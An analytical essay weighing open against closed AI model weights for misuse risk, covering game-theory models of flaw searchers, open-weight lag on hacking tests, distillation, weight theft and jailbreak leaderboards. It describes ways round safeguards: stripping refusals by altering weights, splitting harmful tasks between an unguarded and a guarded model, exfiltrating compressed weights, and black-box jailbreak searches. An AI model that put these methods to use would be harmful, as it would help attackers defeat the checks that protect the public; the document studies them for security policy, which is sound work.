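In the simplest version there are two systems, one open and one closed, and two searchers. Each searcher is either malicious, and will exploit or sell any flaw, or honest, and will report it. Neither knows the other's type. Searching the open system is free, and searching the closed one has a cost. Whoever finds a flaw first wins a reward, which is larger for a malicious searcher. Park and Park think this difference is realistic because ransomware and data theft can bring in millions of dollars, while honest researchers mostly get a modest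 bounty, some reputation and the satisfaction of helping.

Suppose each searcher is malicious with probability 0.2, a find is worth 3 to a malicious searcher and 1 to an honest one, and searching the closed system reduces a searcher's payoff by 0.5. The two searchers are equally skilled, so each wins half the time if they pick the same target. If they pick different targets, both win.

Suppose malicious searchers choose the closed system and honest ones choose the open system, and consider whether either would want to switch. For any one searcher, the other is malicious, and therefore at the closed system, with probability 0.2. Searching the closed system therefore wins with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and searching the open system wins with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

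| Searcher | Expected gain from the closed system | Expected gain from the open system |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 3 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 2.2 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| Honest | 1 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |

Neither type gains by switching targets, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. Both types would prefer the less crowded target, but only a malicious searcher has enough at stake to make searching it worthwhile. An honest searcher therefore finds the open system's flaw first unless both searchers are malicious, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent. In the other 4 percent of cases, both search the closed system and nobody finds the open system's flaw. A malicious searcher finds the closed system's flaw whenever at least one of the two is malicious, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent. In the remaining 64 percent of cases, nobody searches the closed system.

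Economists call this adverse selection. The cost of examining a closed system screens people out, and it screens out the honest ones first.

A high enough search cost keeps everyone out of the closed system. If the cost in the example rises from 0.5 to 2, a malicious searcher gains 3 − 2 = 1 from having the closed system to themselves, less than the 1.5 from sharing the open one. Both searchers then choose the open system, where a malicious searcher finds the flaw 20 percent of the time. The closed system's flaw stays hidden, so the closed system is safer in this case. Park and Park exclude this case from their two-searcher result by requiring the malicious reward to be at least twice the search cost. That result also compares only cases in which somebody finds a flaw.

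Neither restriction is needed when there are many searchers, provided that very strong motives are more common among malicious searchers than among honest ones. As the open system gets crowded, each searcher's chance of being the first to find a flaw there shrinks, until someone with a strong enough motive finds the closed system worth the effort. With enough searchers, a malicious person is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in the closed system than in the open one, even counting the cases in which nobody finds one.

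The number of searchers needn't be very large. Park and Park calculated cautious upper limits on the number needed in a range of settings where a fifth of searchers are malicious. When honest searchers' average motivation was up to three quarters of malicious searchers', between 6 and 63 searchers were enough. The limit rose as the two groups' motivation became almost equal, reaching 4,303 in the most extreme setting, because the cost then no longer separates the groups.

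Attacking an AI model probably takes some money and effort, but not a prohibitive amount. On a closed service, the main obstacle is the effort of replacing banned accounts, more than the price of the requests. It's less clear whether malicious people searching for jailbreaks value them more than honest searchers do. Criminals trade software flaws for large sums, but someone who wants help with a weapon may never earn anything from it, and a generous bounty for reporting a jailbreak could exceed what many ordinary misusers would gain from using it.

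A more technical worry is that the proof assumes at least some honest searchers can search the open system without effort or expense. This is reasonable for software, because people often find flaws by accident. If searching takes everyone even a little effort or money, the result for very large numbers of searchers can fail, although Park and Park expect openness to remain safer at realistic numbers. Someone using a small open-weight model for other work may well find a flaw in it by accident, but examining a leading one properly takes expensive hardware.

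### What counts as open

In this model, Park and Park call a system "open" if people can examine it easily and are welcome to do so. The owner of such a system documents the design, promises not to sue researchers acting in good faith, and perhaps pays them. The model's result depends on openness in this sense, which has little to do with whether the weights are released. A closed-weight developer could therefore be partly open by paying outsiders to attack its safeguards, protecting them from legal threats and explaining how the safeguards work. An open-weight developer would be partly closed if its licence threatened researchers.

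A closed-weight developer can also charge honest and malicious searchers different prices to examine its system, for example by giving vetted researchers free access. In Park and Park's model, both pay the same. If, in the example, honest searchers pay nothing and malicious ones still pay 0.5, and both searchers follow the same rule, honest searchers choose the closed system 62.5 percent of the time. Averaged over both types, a searcher is then equally likely to choose either system and has a 0.75 chance of winning in each. Honest searchers are indifferent between the two, but malicious ones gain 2.25 from the open system and only 1.75 from the closed one. Malicious searchers therefore all choose the open system, where they find the flaw first 30 percent of the time, and they never find the closed system's flaw first.

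The ranking of open and closed therefore reverses once the developer can tell the two kinds of searcher apart. In practice, vetting turns away some people it should approve and approves some it should turn away, and a developer may prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Anthropic had outsiders test Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before launch, but testing by invitation reaches fewer people than an open offer, and how much such audits find is an empirical question. Taken this far, the argument against secrecy supports opening the safeguards to more testing but does not by itself support publishing the weights.

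Park and Park also assume that honest reports lead to repairs. Their model leaves out what happens after a discovery and counts a system as more secure if an honest person is more likely to find its flaw first. They note that AI tools already discover software flaws faster than people can fix them, and suggest that honest searchers may lose interest if their reports achieve less. That loss of interest would strengthen their result about who finds flaws first, but slow repairs would also make it less valuable for the defender to find a flaw first.

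In the original example, whether the open system is safer depends on how many reported flaws the developer fixes. Suppose, pessimistically, that someone eventually exploits every flaw that an honest searcher reports and the developer doesn't fix. Malicious searchers all go to the closed system, so the open one is at risk only from these unfixed flaws. If the developer fixes a share *r* of the reported flaws, attackers exploit the open system with probability 0.96 × (1 − *r*), compared with 0.36 for the closed one. The open system is safer only if 1 − *r* is below 0.36 ÷ 0.96 = 0.375, so the developer has to fix more than 62.5 percent of the reported flaws. That may be easy for software with automatic updates, but it may not be for a language model, depending on whether anyone can repair the model and whether the repair reaches the copy an attacker is using.

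### How language models differ from software

Zingg and colleagues argue that the case for open-source software doesn't directly apply even to a fully transparent model, whose developer publishes the weights, the training data and the training process. They give four reasons, some of which matter more for misuse than others.

First, anyone can rebuild a well-run open-source program from its published code and check, bit by bit, that the result matches the program on offer, but nobody can do this with a leading language model. Training it again would cost too much, and even the same data and procedure would produce different weights because training is partly random. Researchers have proposed ways to prove that particular training produced particular weights, but Zingg and colleagues judge them too fragile, too expensive or limited so far to small models. This lack of reproducibility matters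 mainly for trust in the developer, who might have planted a hidden behaviour, and less when the worry is that a user will misuse an honestly made model.

"Many eyes" reading a model's published weights and training data would find fewer flaws than they would in source code, because the model is harder to interpret. Programmers write code for other people to read, so a reviewer can often tell what a line does. Weights are harder to connect to behaviour, and the training data is too vast to inspect in enough depth. Researchers can still learn things from the weights that they couldn't learn from outside, but the practical way to find many flaws is to try inputs and see what happens, which a closed service also allows. Attackers can retrain the model without understanding its weights.

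Publishing the weights may speed up an attacker more than an honest tester, whereas in Anderson's proof openness speeds up both by the same factor. The difference arises because the attacker needs only one way to get a harmful answer, while the tester wants to find and prevent as many as possible. Zingg and colleagues still see the usual benefits of openness for the parts of an AI system that are ordinary code. For example, some models on public sites come with malicious loading scripts, which reviewers can spot by reading the code.

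Models are also harder to patch than most software. Most software repairs change a few lines, and app stores and automatic updates deliver them. Developers can try to remove a flaw from a model by fine-tuning it or by "unlearning", which aims to erase particular knowledge or abilities, but Zingg and colleagues report that these methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw better. The only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model from scratch, and even a model trained on clean data can produce unsafe answers. Closed models share this weakness, but their developers can change the classifiers around the model when they can't repair the model itself. How well either approach works also needs testing.

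Finally, software flaws and jailbreaks tend to harm different people. A bug in a web browser endangers its users, so they have a good reason to install the fix, and each one who does leaves attackers with fewer targets. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon endangers people who may never have used the model, and the attacker has no reason to install an update that would stop the jailbreak from working. Even if every other user updates, the public is no safer, because the attacker needs only the unpatched copy he or she already has. Zingg and colleagues conclude that, before publishing a model's weights, developers should test the model on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

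On a closed service, the attacker gets the update along with everyone else. This difference weakens the analogy with open-source software more than any other, since publication works so well there largely because the potential victims control the repairs. Hall and colleagues themselves mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, because flaws in biosecurity are similarly hard to fix.

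## The view that withholding only buys time

A safeguard on one model stops an attacker only until the attacker can get an equally capable model without that safeguard. People who hold this view can accept that a developer's classifiers work well and that the developer closes accounts promptly. They still expect the protection to end once somebody releases an open-weight model that is about as capable, because attackers can then download that model instead of defeating the closed model's safeguards.

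In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe drew this conclusion from GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) published in June 2026. Saxe argued that attackers had previously faced serious difficulty using AI agents, but that nobody could stop them from using GLM-5.2 to run long hacking tasks unobserved. Saxe expected a black market to grow up around hosted copies of such models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords. Meanwhile, Anthropic was withholding Mythos from most network defenders, which may do more harm than good if attackers have a model that is nearly as capable.

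### Marginal risk

This view rests on the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with a released model beyond what they could do without it. They can already search the web, read textbooks, hire an expert and use any public model. A new model that repeats what these sources offer adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

A closed model's safeguards prevent fewer successful attacks as open-weight models improve. Suppose that attackers succeed at some task 60 percent of the time with a closed model whose safeguards are off, 20 percent of the time with the safeguards on, and 40 percent of the time with the best open-weight model. Someone who tests only the closed model will conclude that its safeguards prevent 40 successes in every 100 attempts. But attackers who can't get past the safeguards will switch to the open-weight model and succeed 40 times, so the safeguards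 prevent only 20 successes, and they will prevent none once an open-weight model reaches 60 percent.

Developers who publish weights can use this reasoning to judge a release, as OpenAI did when it studied how dangerous attackers could make its own open-weight model. The reasoning works less well for a long series of releases. If each of ten open-weight models raises attackers' success rate by two percentage points over the one before, each developer can truthfully say its own model added little, yet together they have added 20 points. The reasoning also leaves everyone dependent on the least cautious developer. If a dozen companies guard models of a given ability, one company that publishes an equal model makes most of that effort pointless.

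### How far open-weight models lag

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag for hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the lag as the time between the release of a closed model and the later release of an open-weight model that roughly equals it. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

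AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what software does without its source code. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest need an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. The other was a set of "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On the one AISI describes in detail, an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

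| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Equal to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Equal to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

DeepSeek's result on the range falls outside the headline figure because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the best closed models for hacking when it came out. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for one step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The ranges also have no defenders to stop the attack. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

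The difference in price between models strengthens the third view. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, although repeated attempts won't help with a step the model can never complete.

AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. At first, open-weight models didn't match it. AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. NIST reports that Kimi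 K3 scored 32 percent, better than GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability, and the lag can shrink while the difference grows. Suppose that the length of task a model can complete doubles every eight months and that open-weight models are eight months behind. They can then handle tasks half as long as closed models can. If the length starts doubling every four months and the lag shrinks to six months, open-weight models can handle tasks only about a third as long (2^(−6/4) ≈ 0.35). Although the lag is shorter, the safeguards on closed models now cover more ability that attackers can't get elsewhere.

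### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

The next model from Z.ai, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai launched the model on August 14, 2026 and released the weights two weeks later. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months earlier and judged it too dangerous for general release.

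Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview for Anthropic and concluded that both have strong abilities to build complete exploits without human help. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives their results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on those tasks.

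A difference of 6 in 410 attempts could easily be chance, so the first test doesn't justify ranking one model above the other. The second test had too few successes to show much more than that both models can do something their predecessors couldn't. Anthropic's researchers also tried GLM-5.3 on more realistic work. One of them had it examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

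CAISI's assessment, published on September 17, looks less favourable to GLM-5.3. Vonk reports that CAISI found it about four months behind the best US models overall, with 61.1 percent on ExploitBench against 100 percent for the best US score. CAISI gave credit for partial progress and counted the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and averaged over attempts. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which by September was no longer its strongest model, so GLM-5.3 could equal it and still trail the best US models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's own figures also put GLM-5.3 behind a newer model, Mythos 5, at turning flaws into working attacks, with 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against 78.0 percent, though slightly ahead at finding flaws.

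According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed 3 of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

GLM-5.3 refuses blatant requests, but Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the method. The lowest figure came from wording alone, and the highest from altering the weights to remove the refusals. Vonk reports that the alteration took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400, and that Anthropic thought an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. It cut the model's refusals of clearly harmful requests from more than 90 percent to between 2 and 12 percent, and the model did no worse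 on science questions. Most attackers don't need to pay for this themselves, because other people put altered copies online within days of the release.

Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards on. But only the attack by wording fairly compared the two models' safeguards. The other two needed either the weights or more control over the model than Anthropic's service gives its users. The difference in results reflects who runs the model more than how well Anthropic trains refusals, so it supports the barrier view for as long as Claude has abilities that GLM-5.3 lacks.

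Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a finding that open weights are dangerous suits its business. Vonk makes this point and notes that Anthropic left out Z.ai's two-week delay, which Z.ai said it used for safety evaluation and hardening. CAISI doesn't sell models, which makes its tests a useful check, and they show GLM-5.3 only months behind. Hardware is still an obstacle because the full model needs data-centre machines, but a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, runs on equipment that costs about $5,000 to $15,000, according to *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026). In one of Anthropic's sessions, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

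These tests measure what an attacker could do, but it is harder to tell what attackers have done. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discuss how easily GLM-5.2 could be jailbroken. That is good evidence of interest, but measuring marginal risk requires knowing how many attacks succeeded only because of the model, which these discussions don't show.

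### How capability leaves a closed model

A rival can match a closed model's abilities through its own research, as Z.ai partly did by training on security tasks. A rival can also get some of those abilities from the closed model itself.

In distillation, a rival collects a strong model's answers to large numbers of requests and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Withholding the weights doesn't prevent this, because distillation needs only the outputs. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. A classifier on the original developer's server can block answers about weapons or exploits, but training on harmless answers about programming still makes the rival's model better at programming, which is a large part of hacking.

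In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. Reuters also quoted an unnamed US official saying the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

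This disagreement matters for the third view. If distillation explains most of the catching up, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting distillation and closing the accounts involved. If it explains little, they can't do much about the lag.

Some evidence suggests that distilled models are weaker than they look. A White House memo of April 2026 made this claim, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. But dualuse's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model that some people allege was distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on dualuse's private set of ten hacking scenarios, one of them based on a flaw at a major American bank. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and the allegation may be false. Even so, a distilled model could overtake the original in one field, because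 its developer can keep training it there.

Stealing the weights would eliminate the lag, at least for the thief, but their size is one obstacle. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At the usual 16 bits each, a closed model of that size would fill 640 gigabytes. An intruder in the developer's network who could send out 5 gigabytes a day without standing out from normal traffic would need 128 days to copy everything.

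Compressing the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to run models more cheaply, cuts the copying time from 128 days to 32. A thief can compress the weights further than an ordinary user would, because a thief can tolerate slow unpacking and repair some of the damage to the model with further training. At one bit per weight, the copying would take eight days.

The time matters mainly because it gives the developer a chance to notice the theft. If the developer's checks have a 5 percent chance of catching the intruder each day, a theft that takes *n* days has a 0.95^*n* chance of finishing undetected.

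| Bits per weight | Days to copy | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 0.1 percent |
| 4 | 32 | 19 percent |
| 1 | 8 | 66 percent |

A developer can respond by capping how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. This is fairly practical because a model's legitimate output is mostly text, which takes up little space. An intruder might try to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. To detect that, the developer can rerun a sample of requests on separate machines and check whether the model would have given those answers. Small differences between machines make it hard to require an exact match, so some hidden data could still get through, but much more slowly.

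A stolen model also differs from a published one in who gets it. A government that stole the weights would have good reason to keep them to itself. One capable attacker would then have an unguarded model, but criminals without ties to that government would still face the safeguards unless the stolen copy leaked.

An attacker may not need to extract a closed model's abilities if they can combine it with an unguarded open-weight model. The open-weight model handles the parts of a task that the closed one would refuse, and the closed one handles difficult parts that look harmless. The split attack that Brown and colleagues tried on GPT-5 fits this pattern, since an unguarded model can break a task into harmless-looking pieces and then put the answers together.

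Safeguards on the closed model stop such an attack only if at least one step is both too hard for the open-weight model and recognisably harmful on its own. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the open-weight model can manage 16. If only one of the other four looks harmful, a good classifier can still block the whole attack. But if the next open-weight model can manage that step too, the attacker can take the three harmless-looking steps to the closed model. The safeguards can therefore fail well before open-weight models catch up completely. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step attack and then stalled, so an attacker would have needed help from that point on. Whether a safeguarded model would help depends on how harmless the step where GLM-5.2 stalled looks out of context.

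### What a few months can buy

Defenders of closed weights can accept most of this and reply that a delay prevents some harm even if nobody uses the time to prepare. If unguarded access to a model would lead to ten extra serious attacks a month, a six-month delay would prevent 60. Each stronger closed model also starts a new delay, so attackers stay some months behind for as long as closed developers keep their lead.

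Whether withholding weights keeps helping depends on the kind of harm. In a contest between attackers and defenders, such as the search for software flaws, having the more capable model remains useful at every level of ability. But some harms require only a fixed level of ability. Once an open-weight model can guide someone through making a known pathogen, safeguards on later closed models no longer protect against that danger, however much more capable those models are.

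A lead of some months helps more if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once maintainers fix a vulnerability, GLM-5.3 can't exploit it in an up-to-date system. Such a programme is also the best answer to Saxe's complaint, because it lets a developer withhold the weights and still give defenders access to the model. But it helps only the defenders whom the developer admits, and a small hospital is less likely to be admitted than a large software company. Defenders whom Anthropic turns away can still use GLM-5.3, a benefit that Fasano and colleagues acknowledge.

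Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair. Fixing 10,000 flaws in 150 days would require about 67 repairs a day, and each repair would then have to reach the affected machines. Anthropic notes that a large share of real-world harm comes from vulnerabilities that are already public but patched on only some devices.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this for the research organisation Epoch AI with Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. The lead therefore helps most with software that updates itself quickly, and much less with equipment that its owners rarely update or can't. jyn argues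 that companies should use the remaining lead to fix flaws across the whole industry with the strongest models, and thinks they have about a year to do it.

Biological defences take longer than software updates because a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. COVID-19 vaccines were produced extraordinarily fast, but the first large-scale vaccinations in Western countries still began only in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A lead of four to seven months would have run out well before then. AISI's figures cover only hacking, though, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

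Someone preparing for the misuse of an AI model has to guard against many possible pathogens, including some that don't exist yet, whereas the vaccine developers of 2020 knew which virus they were fighting. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks would help against a wide range of airborne pathogens. Governments could start on both immediately, but refitting a country's buildings takes years.

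## Whether attackers need the weights: tests of closed models

If people can get harmful help from a closed model by sending it text, withholding the weights protects much less than supporters of the first view suppose. Tests in 2026 had mixed results. The same set of attacks broke the safeguards of two leading closed models for a few hundred dollars or less and failed completely against two others.

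### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the most direct comparison. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) tested four closed-weight flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They used each model through its company's service, as a paying customer would.

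Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a field. An attacker who finds one can keep using it, whereas a jailbreak that works once may have depended on luck or the wording of that request. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on at least 75 percent of 72 test requests. The researchers applied this threshold separately to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the requests in each field were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and the other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

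The team built the attacks from 67 techniques, collected mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. They tested each attack on eight requests per field, then 24, then all 72, and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half the requests in either of the first two rounds.

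Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal in at least one field against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 hand-built attacks, 385 (77 percent) were universal against Grok and 231 (46 percent) against Gemini. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The prices that made the news, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are averages for the random search: what it cost, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, but has to find it and then confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for such an attacker, treating near-identical jailbreaks as one discovery:

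| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that an attack on Grok that worked in every field cost $58. The technical report doesn't support this, since the team found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 with either set of attacks.

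These prices cover only model usage by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker who lacked the toolkit or had to keep replacing banned accounts would pay more. The graders checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct, so the results show how often the models complied, not how much the answers would have helped.

### What it means that two models held

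Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in the sense that none of 1,500 prepared attacks reached the 75 percent mark. FAR.AI adds that an attacker would probably have to spend more than about $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists. That figure comes from the rule of three. If *n* independent trials all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 failures the limit is 0.3 percent, so an attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try at least 333 attacks before one works.

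If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 attacks on the same models without success, the same formula would have given a minimum ten times as high. The $14,200 figure therefore depends heavily on how many attacks the team tried, and it can't show how far the models exceed that minimum. Timm and colleagues give the same minimum for Grok 4.5 in biology, where they also found no successful attack.

The minimum also applies only to people who search in this way. The team left out "dynamic" attacks, in which a program tries an input on the live model and uses the result to adjust the next one, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. In February 2026, AISI, the British institute that measured the lag in hacking skills, published one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it said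 produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This black-box method doesn't need the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI may have strengthened their defences against it by July, but FAR.AI's results don't show whether they had.

A dynamic attack on a closed service requires a long series of related requests, which monitoring can detect. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum sends no such series, so monitoring is more useful against the person who discovers a jailbreak than against the people who later use it.

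The 75 percent threshold excludes some jailbreaks that an attacker could still use. For example, one that worked on 40 percent of requests would count as a failure. The automated graders were also cautious about counting successes. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the graders had missed 23.6 percent of the real successes and counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes.

The graders missed a third of the successes in biology. If that rate applied throughout, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67 percent and fail to qualify, so the empty biology column is less reassuring than it looks. Grading errors can't fully explain the empty column, though, because the same graders counted ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3, the previous version. The results for Anthropic and OpenAI look more reliable. Reviewers read 100 randomly chosen responses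 from each of two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

### Single answers and reusable jailbreaks

A model can resist every universal jailbreak in a test and still give a harmful answer now and then. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public jailbreaking contests, measures this second kind of failure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons will succeed. The attempts include both single messages and longer conversations. If attempts were independent, the figures for three closed models released in November 2026 would translate as follows:

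| Model | Chemical: chance per attempt | Chemical: attempts for an even chance | Biological: chance per attempt | Biological: attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 percent | 50 | 2.9 percent | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 percent | 30 | 3.3 percent | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 percent | 12 | 6.2 percent | 11 |

A patient attacker who wanted one answer could still get it at any of these success rates. But a serious project probably needs many answers, which makes a reusable jailbreak much more valuable. Suppose a project needs 20 harmful answers. At a success rate of 2.9 percent per attempt, getting them takes about 690 attempts, while a universal jailbreak that works 75 percent of the time would need about 27. If the developer flags half of all attempts and bans an account after five flags, the first attacker goes through about 69 accounts and the second about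 three. Preventing universal jailbreaks therefore also makes a developer's monitoring much more effective, even if the model sometimes gives a harmful answer.

Success rates also varied widely between models in Gray Swan's contests. In the one that ran from November 16 to 27, participants broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3 percent of attempts and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4 percent. In the contest figures that Gray Swan publishes, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke a model at least once.

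UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable* (2025) reports that the time AISI's own experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies.

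AISI published these figures in December 2025, before the release of any model in FAR.AI's comparison, so they may understate how long the best-protected models would now take to break. They also describe specialists who adapt as they go, which FAR.AI's prepared attacks could not do. A government or a well-funded criminal group could easily spare a few hours of a specialist's time. Someone without such skills may in practice never succeed unless a specialist shares the result.

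US government investigators set themselves an easier task when they secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, covers the tests. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators got an attack plan they judged feasible from each service in under 12 hours. Two plans involved a homemade bomb, and two involved a physical attack on the electrical grid.

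GAO's findings are compatible with FAR.AI's result for Claude and GPT, because GAO tested before Fable 5 came out and needed one workable plan from each service, whereas FAR.AI needed one jailbreak that would work across a field. Much of the planning for a physical attack also uses ordinary information about places and times, which a classifier designed to detect weapons science may not block. GAO assigned the services to the two scenarios at random and hid their names in the results, so nobody can use its findings to rank them.

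### Refusals by the model and by the service

When a closed model's user gets a refusal, either the model has declined or a separate program has blocked the exchange. The difference matters for what the private weights are protecting. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a Safety Index on December 1 that separates the two. The index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether models keep refusing when users try common adversarial techniques. The score gives more weight to how often a model refuses harmful requests, but it also counts how often the model answers harmless ones, so a model can't come first by refusing everything.

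Suppose two closed models each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests. The first model declines 90 itself, and the service it runs on blocks the other five. The second declines 40 itself, and its service blocks 55. Both look equally safe from outside, but someone who stole the weights and ran them unchanged would get 90 refusals from the first model and only 40 from the second. A developer that relies more on the service therefore loses more of its protection if the weights get out. The thief could also train away the model's own refusals.

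This kind of split can make the model look weaker than it is. If a classifier blocks a request before the model sees it, the refusal counts toward the service's total, even though the model might have refused anyway. In the second case above, the stolen model could refuse far more than 40. To find out, the developer has to run the same requests with the classifiers off, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra for its system card.

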